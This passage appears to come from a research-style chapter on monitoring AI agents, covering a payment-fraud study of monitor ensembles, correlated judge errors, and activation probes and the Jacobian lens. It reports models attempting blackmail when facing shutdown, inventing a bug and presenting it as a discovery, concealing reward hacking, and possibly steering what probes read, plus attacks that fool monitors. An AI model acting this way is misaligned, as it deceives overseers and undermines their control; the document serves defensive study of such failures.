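In both studies, the monitors that an attack reliably fooled into approving a fraud always shared a source. In 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases in the confirmation study, any mistaken approvals all came from monitors reading a single source.

Part of this result follows from the design, because a forged invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads it. Two other findings don't. Model diversity gave little protection, and the sets of monitors that failed together included all four models reading a source. The justification also had little effect, although all twelve monitors read it and it could have caused mistaken approvals across every source. In the pilot, it caused one mistaken approval in 4,320 verdicts. In the confirmation study, no justification made its target approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that justification, even though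 the attacker could see how close most monitors were to approving.

Stronger models did no better when the record was forged. In a later test that was not pre-registered, Zanolini ran the pilot's attacks on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Across 2,040 verdicts, the models were wrong whenever the monitor's own source showed a false account or amount, and right otherwise.

The reader model's strength did matter when an attacker added a misleading message to a source without forging the payment details. In the pilot, one such message led the affected Llama and Qwen readers to approve nearly half of the frauds, Gemma to approve a third, and Ministral 1%. Opus, Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon saw the same message and approved none. These misses were recoverable, because a better reader of the same source avoided them.

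### Wrong refusals followed the model

Misleading text in the justification was much better at getting monitors to block correct payments. The most effective attacks in the confirmation study fooled eight to ten of the twelve monitors at once, across all three sources.

Whether a monitor failed depended mainly on which model it used. Zanolini aimed 38 of these attacks at particular model families. All 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments, compared with 17 for Qwen, 9 for Llama and none for Gemma, the smallest of the four. In a similar test, DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, blocked 45% of correct payments, while Opus, Astra and Argon blocked none.

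When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, none of these attacks fooled any monitor half the time. Hiding the text removed the attack, so this result doesn't show that the models had become more robust. But it does show that an extra record can do harm. The agent wrote the justification, so showing it to the monitors exposed all twelve to the same attack, even though they didn't need it to check a payment.

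### Counting votes and counting sources

Zanolini then compared rules for combining the twelve verdicts, using attacks held back from tuning. The source-counting rule approves a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them.

| Rule for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 monitors approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
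| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Weighted vote, with more weight for more accurate monitors | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Counting votes does badly because the two kinds of attack require conflicting thresholds. A forged source can produce four mistaken approvals, so a safe threshold must be at least five. But an attack that makes ten monitors refuse a correct payment leaves only two approvals, so approving that payment requires a threshold of two or lower. The source-counting rule counts four approvals from monitors that read the same invoice as one piece of evidence, and two approvals from monitors that read different records as two.

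The weighted vote recovers most of the loss by giving less weight to easily fooled models. But it needs examples of attacks to set the weights, and new attacks may fool different models. When a simulated attacker who knew the rule chose the worst of the tested attacks, the weighted vote blocked 60% of correct payments and the source-counting rule blocked 10%.

The gap between 7.4% and 0.9% has an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Nearly all the payments tested were under attack, so neither figure predicts how many payments a company would block on an ordinary day. The gap was smaller, at 3.6 to 5.3 points, when Zanolini tuned the rules without any attacks aimed at one of the model families. In three of the four cases, it was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a difference of practical importance.

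The source-counting rule is safe only if an attacker can corrupt only one source at a time. Even then, one mistaken approval from a reader of another source is enough to let a fraud through, which happened in about 0.1% of cases. A stricter rule, which required two approvers outside any one source, stopped those frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

### Why false alarms rise

Blocking a correct payment is a false alarm. When every monitor must approve a payment, any one of them can block it, so each added monitor can cause more false alarms, as in the earlier example of 1,000 harmful acts.

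Good monitors can also be too cautious. Zanolini found by accident that Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice email contained what looked like a trace of tampering, even though Opus reported that all the payment details matched. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Suppose two of three monitors each independently refuse 30% of correct payments, and the third always approves. Then 49% of correct payments go through if all three must approve, and 91% if two approvals are enough.

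### The worst-case test that failed

The 0.9% figure is an average over many attacks. Zanolini also tested whether any rule could handle every attack in the confirmation study, and found that none could with the twelve monitors.

One attack made ten monitors refuse correct payments. Only two monitors, a Qwen model and a Gemma model, still approved them, and both read the invoice. A forged invoice could lead the same two monitors to approve a fraudulent payment while the other ten refused it. A rule based only on the verdicts would therefore have to pay in both cases or refuse in both. Zanolini reported this outcome as a negative result, having committed in advance to do so.

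Zanolini had also planned a version with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine. This is an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the vendor record. It doesn't read the justification, so misleading text has no effect on it, and it still approved correct payments under the attack that broke the original group. That meant the approvers had read two sources between them, and the larger group passed the worst-case test. In this group, the source-counting rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule.

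The rule engine added no new evidence, because four language models already read the vendor record. It helped because the attack had left that record intact. All four models had refused payments that the record showed to be correct, so a different monitor reading the same record could recover from their errors. Adding a monitor to an existing channel was therefore useful here, as long as the new monitor did not share the others' weakness.

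The rule engine can still fail if somebody forges the vendor record. Zanolini calculates that a company would need three rule engines, each checking an independent record, to keep approving correct payments despite an attacker who could forge one record and mislead every language model. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, this task would not need language models. Language models are useful where the evidence is an email or a web page, or where the action has no fields to compare, such as a change to a program.

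The runs with frontier models give little evidence about whether to count votes or sources. Opus and Astra ignored the misleading justifications, so the source-counting rule and several vote-counting rules made no errors on the held-back attacks. With three copies of DeepSeek, each on a different source, even the best of the rules that stopped fraud blocked about a third of correct payments. Counting sources helps most when some monitors are easy to mislead and others are not.

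### Errors that language models share

Zanolini's monitors approved the same frauds because they shared a forged record. Language models also make the same mistakes on genuine records. In 2025, Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on some tests two models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time, presumably counting only questions that both got wrong. The same year, Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

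Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The panel's effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It equals k if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

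When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Those sentences therefore contained enough information to avoid many of the panel's errors, but identifying the best judge requires cases with known answers.

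Kohli's panel included some old models, whereas Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of 400 choices, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Across all the frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company, so switching supplier added little independence.

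Language models may also share errors with other kinds of judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that their errors correlated with those of a judge called a decision model. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading by every judge and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers, but the data could not separate them. Whatever the cause, averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove errors they all make, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

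### When a different model helps

A different model can catch something the first one read but misjudged, so diversity can help with recoverable misses. The best evidence for this in code monitoring comes from Koran and colleagues (2026), who combined versions of one small model with different instructions or training. Of their diverse groups of five, 94.6% did better than a single call to a larger model at about the same cost.

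In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) used the same data to test whether monitors from different model families do even better. Twenty-four models checked 1,375 short programs for deliberate backdoors, and 172 of the programs had one. Jha scored how well each model ranked backdoored programs above honest ones while keeping false alarms to 10% or less. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.05.

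The best single model scored 0.803 and the best pair 0.808, a difference that Jha attributes to chance. When Jha chose monitors on one set of backdoors and tested them on another, the best single model scored 0.733. A group of three chosen for skill scored 0.723, and a group chosen only because its members disagreed scored 0.068, barely better than guessing.

Strong monitors agreed with each other largely because they found the same backdoors, while weak monitors disagreed because they made mistakes in different places. Low agreement can therefore be a sign of poor monitoring.

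Suppose a strong monitor catches 80% of harmful changes and flags 1% of honest ones. A company adds a weak monitor from another family, which catches 15% of harmful changes and flags 10% of honest ones. Its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If either monitor can raise an alarm, detection rises from 80% to 83%, but false alarms rise from 1% to nearly 11%. The weak monitor is nearly useless, even though its independent errors make it look ideal by a measure of diversity.

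Hossain and colleagues saw something similar when they added five small models to a panel of six frontier models. The effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just Sol, Opus and Grok. On a second set of choices, about safety, the enlarged panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%. A gain in independence is therefore a poor predictor of a gain in accuracy.

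Jha's results are compatible with those of Koran and colleagues, who compared their groups with a baseline monitor rather than with each group's best member. By that measure, one of Jha's groups beat its baseline by 52%. A company that can't tell which of its monitors is best may still gain from using several. But Jha found that better instructions could more than triple one model's score, while pairing a monitor with one from another model family gave no measurable benefit over pairing it with one from its own. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and each family had too few strong ones to rule out a small benefit.

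### When the monitors agree and are wrong

Some systems call in a person only when two automatic reviewers disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can miss in security triage, the sorting of alerts by severity. The two reviewers were simple statistical models, not language models. One used decision trees and the other compared each case with similar past cases, but both used the same 30 measurements of network traffic.

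Each reviewer was wrong on about 19% to 20% of the 82,332 cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The reviewers agreed with each other in 57.2% of the cases that the combined system got wrong, and in 90.6% of the cases where it rated a threat as less severe than it was.

The 90.6% is partly a result of the system always taking the more severe rating when the two reviewers disagreed. This rule removed most of the dangerous errors where they disagreed but left those where both were wrong together. Going by the figures, the share would have been about 41% without the rule, which still leaves many dangerous errors that a person would never have seen.

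McDonnell and colleagues then replaced the reviewer that relied on past cases with another type of model. On the network data, this reduced dangerous errors by 0.64 percentage points. On hospital data, where the task was to predict which patients would soon return, it increased them by 3.1 points. The increase occurred because the new model made many of the same mistakes as the decision trees. A company has to test a second reviewer alongside the first on cases with known answers, since a different method doesn't guarantee different errors.

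The forged invoice would defeat a system of this kind because three judges reading it would agree, so the system would not call in a person. If each judge read a different record, the forgery would cause the disagreement needed to call one in.

### How far the payment results carry

Zanolini's preprint is by a single independent researcher and covers one invented task. The twelve main monitors were small models, and most of the frontier models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. An attack success rate of zero is evidence only about the attacks Zanolini tried. The 0.9% and 7.4% figures come from pre-registered runs, which makes them more trustworthy than figures from the later, unplanned runs, but they may not apply to other tasks.

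The clean pattern of wrong approvals may also depend on good instructions. Under the first version, the Llama monitor reading the vendor record approved 6 of 20 frauds with no attack. Zanolini rewrote the instructions before collecting any attack data. If the monitors were noisier, those reading different sources would more often wrongly approve the same fraud, and the source-counting rule would let more frauds through.

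Payments suit this approach because an account number is either right or wrong and appears in several records. But a payment can match every record and still be wrong to make, for instance because an employee requested it dishonestly. Zanolini left such cases out.

Code is harder to check this way. Zanolini suggests checking proposed changes against both a program's tests and its specification. In the online shop, a specification that requires approval for every refund would expose the altered refund condition but would not show whether the agent had altered it on purpose.

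The sources also have to be independent, and two that draw on the same upstream data count as one. A faked tool call like those in the July intrusion would appear in both an agent's transcript and a dashboard built from that transcript.

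## Adding a reading of the model's internal activations

An agent has less control over its activations than over what it writes. A company that runs a model can read the model's activations, and Anthropic and Google have both built monitors that do this alongside monitors that read text.

### How a probe works

Engineers start with a collection of exchanges between users and a model, each labelled harmful or harmless. They run every exchange through the model and save the activations at each token. The simplest kind of probe, a *linear probe*, has one weight for every number it reads. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

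p(harmful) = σ(W·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only W and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

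Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token so that it can stop an answer midway. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and give most weight in training to the passages that the probe rates as most harmful, so the harmless opening has little effect on training.

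### What activations add to the text

For a given model, the text determines the activations. Anyone with the full transcript and the model's weights can run the text through the model again and get practically the same activations. Activations therefore can't reveal a fact that is in neither the text nor the weights. If the online shop's agent has no information about who owns the archive address, no probe can reveal the owner.

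The activations add information about the model. When two models write the same flawed line of code, one by mistake and the other on purpose, their activations may still differ because their weights do. Activations are also the only place to look for reasoning that a model did not write down.

A probe adds less when the harm is already in the text, as when a user asks for help with a weapon. A text monitor can then check the same request, though the probe also benefits from the guarded model's processing of it. In Fayyazi and colleagues' paired tasks, for example, text monitors did about as well as a classifier that read activations.

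The Anthropic and Google systems both look for harmful requests from users, so they are mainly evidence about recoverable misses.

### Anthropic's combined classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built their system to stop users from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange also goes to a text classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision depends on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

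In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in a "shadow deployment", a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. The table compares the system with three text-only systems. A high-risk breach is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | High-risk breaches per million attack queries | Real queries refused |
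|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The system refused 0.05% of queries, slightly more than the two text classifiers run in sequence. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

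The lower breach rate is weak evidence that the probe improved detection. Testers found one breach in about 198,000 queries with the probe, and five in 569,000 with the two text classifiers. At the text classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 breaches on average, with a nearly even chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models.

A test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, so they must have caught some that it missed. The main results don't include the number of these attacks or show that the probe recognised them by itself. Averaging the two monitors' scores can expose an attack that each scores as only moderately suspicious,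 because fewer harmless exchanges get suspicious scores from both.

In the production system, the text classifier never receives the 94.5% of traffic that the probe rates as harmless, so it cannot correct the probe when that traffic includes an attack. This saves money but creates a coverage blind spot for the classifier, so it is worthwhile only if the probe's threshold is low enough.

### Google's probes for Gemini

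In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products, but the figures below come from test sets. The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the text of each prompt.

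| Test | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
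| False alarms on ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. Flash missed 8.7% of these attacks and the selected probe missed 2.4%. The probe must therefore have caught at least 72% of the attacks that Flash missed, even if Flash also missed every attack that the probe missed. By the same reasoning, Flash caught at least 48% of the multi-turn attacks that the probe missed. Each therefore catches some attacks that the other misses, although Kramár and colleagues don't report the overlap case by case. The probe also raised more false alarms on ordinary prompts, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more readily.

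In the combined system, the probe decides clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone. A cheaper setting had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower overall error than every probe.

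Cheaper monitoring can improve coverage indirectly. Anthropic's monitors cover 0.2% or less of some kinds of internal traffic, and a probe could score all of it at little cost. But the probe would have to detect sabotage by agents, which is a different task from detecting a user's request for help with hacking.

### Words the model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for reading concepts from activations when the text doesn't mention them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. It is not a trained probe, and it needs no labelled examples. For each layer, the researchers work out how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

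J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activations at the chosen layer and h_final is those at the last layer. Multiplying h by J, then applying the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into words, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is inclined to say at some point, though not necessarily next.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. To check whether the model was using this concept, they swapped the part of the activations that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant". The answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that the lens often reads steps the model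 relies on.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 read emails about an executive who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the parts of the activations that represented "fake", "fictional" and related words. With these removed, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none, and said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. A text monitor could therefore have seen the model's suspicion in most of the original runs, but the text did not show that this suspicion was helping to prevent blackmail.

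In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. This evidence is weaker because it consists of words that fit the transcript, and the researchers already knew the outcome, an advantage the reviewers of old mammograms also had.

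Comparisons with a control model give better evidence. One model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its training, and to conceal that aim. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" near the start of its replies even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared with the control model. The logit lens, an older method, missed both words when the researchers applied it to the misaligned model's activations at the same points.

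Outside confirmation is limited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which tests the basic method but not the results on Claude.

### What stays unread

The patterns the lens picks out account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations. According to Anthropic, they aren't involved in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

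Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example in line breaks. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. The model broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared in the lens when the researchers asked the model for the count, although it had used the information both times. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might miss a well-practised form of misbehaviour in the same way.

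The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a bug, when Sonnet 4.5 suspected that it was in a test, and when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that somebody had given it fabricated search results. A monitor that flagged every "fake" would therefore flag honest models that had noticed someone else's deception as well as dishonest ones. The lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, its results for the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some results from later layers make no sense to people.

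These experiments don't establish a false-alarm rate for routine monitoring. In one comparison, the researchers tested models on 40 coding prompts, and the control model showed almost no words associated with deception. Even zero false alarms in 40 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. By comparison, Anthropic's classifier for weapons requests refuses 0.05% of traffic.

### When a probe finds nothing

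Mahran's Corollary 16 is about what we can conclude from a probe. Let φ(s) be the model's activations in situation s and p be the probe's output on them.

If p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂).

If the probe gives different readings for two situations, the model's activations must differ too. Getting the same reading doesn't show that the activations are the same, because the probe may have discarded a difference. Suppose a model has only two activations and the probe adds them. The activations (3, 5) and (5, 3) both give 8, so the probe can't distinguish them.

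A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it discards nearly all the information in them. If it fails to detect a distinction, that proves the distinction is absent from the activations only if the probe preserves all the information in them. A probe that output all the activations unchanged would meet this condition, but somebody would still have to interpret them.

A positive result doesn't show that a model intends fraud, because a model would also need to distinguish honest payments from fraudulent ones to avoid fraud. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe may also recover information that the model encodes but doesn't use. Their swaps and removals address this by showing whether behaviour changes.

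When a probe doesn't flag an action, that can still be evidence that the action is harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. If the probe doesn't flag an action, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 1 in 10,000. But if the probe catches only 10% of the harmful actions that this model would really take, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,100.

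### From a coverage miss to a discrimination miss

Suppose the online shop's agent plans 100 acts of sabotage without writing down any of its reasoning. For a monitor that reads only text, the planning is a coverage blind spot. The shop then adds a probe that reads the activations behind every act, and the probe catches 30 of the acts. Coverage of the planning has risen from 0% to 100%, but 70 acts still go undetected, and these are now discrimination misses.

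The shop has made progress because it can now try to improve the probe by training it on more examples, reading more layers or using a different method. Changing the method can work, as it did when the Jacobian lens found a hidden aim that the logit lens had missed.

Some of the 70 misses may remain undetectable, and the probe's failure doesn't show which ones. Even access to all the weights may not be enough to tell, as with the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

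### Artificial examples and new conditions

A probe learns from examples, and almost all the available examples of AI sabotage are artificial. It might learn to recognise how researchers write test scenarios and then miss real sabotage. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this concern for misuse. They trained their probe on synthetic data and tested it on attacks by people whose work was not in the training set, and it let through about 1.4% of them. Attackers provide a steady supply of realistic misuse, but companies have no comparable supply of real sabotage by their own models.

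The Jacobian lens is not trained on labelled examples, but its tests on hidden aims still used artificial models. One of these models was trained on documents describing how to cheat at coding, then went through further training in which it learned to cheat on tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in the lens's output before that second stage, so the lens may have picked up the subject of the documents as well as the model's intentions. Later safety training weakened the signal, although the model still misbehaved on some coding tasks.

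Conditions can also change between training and use. The plain linear probe for Gemini missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. A 200-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up about 0.02% of that average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed only 3.0% of these attacks, without any long prompts in training. Using the highest score risks false alarms, since a long prompt offers many chances for one. One of the other designs caught all the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

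Training a probe on long prompts also works. The resulting probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. It still missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns, so a probe that handles one change in conditions may not handle another. A new model normally needs a new probe, because its activations don't mean the same thing as the old model's.

### Shared training data

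Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the same exchanges as the text classifiers, with labels from another text classifier. If that classifier wrongly labeled an attack as harmless, the probe learned to pass it too, so we might expect the probe to repeat the text monitors' mistakes.

When Cunningham and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked recorded attacks, the probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than another text classifier did. The probe was also nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, which matters because monitors can disagree simply because one of them is bad, as Jha found with code monitors. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier helped more than adding the second text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for scoring, which makes the results look better, but the probe and the Haiku classifier did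 almost as well with equal weights.

The two monitors can still share blind spots. If the training data contains nothing like a new attack, both may miss it. Training the probe on examples from a separate source could reduce that risk.

### Can a model control its activations?

Current models have some control over what a probe reads, so the probe is a less independent channel. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. A model might therefore be able to make the lens show harmless words while it does something else.

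Hiding a thought seems harder. The researchers told a model not to think about a particular concept while it copied a sentence. They tried 40 concepts, and the forbidden one reached the top five words in nearly every trial. A gentler instruction to ignore the concept worked better, but some concepts still appeared. This is an awkward test of suppression because the instruction names the concept and so brings it up.

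Training can change the readings more deeply. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens even when nobody interrupted the model. On a test of whether it would admit to inventing a bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the parts of the activations that represented the ethical words raised the score to 0.22. The words reflected a real change in behaviour in this experiment, but the experiment did not test whether training could produce the same words in a model that remained dishonest.
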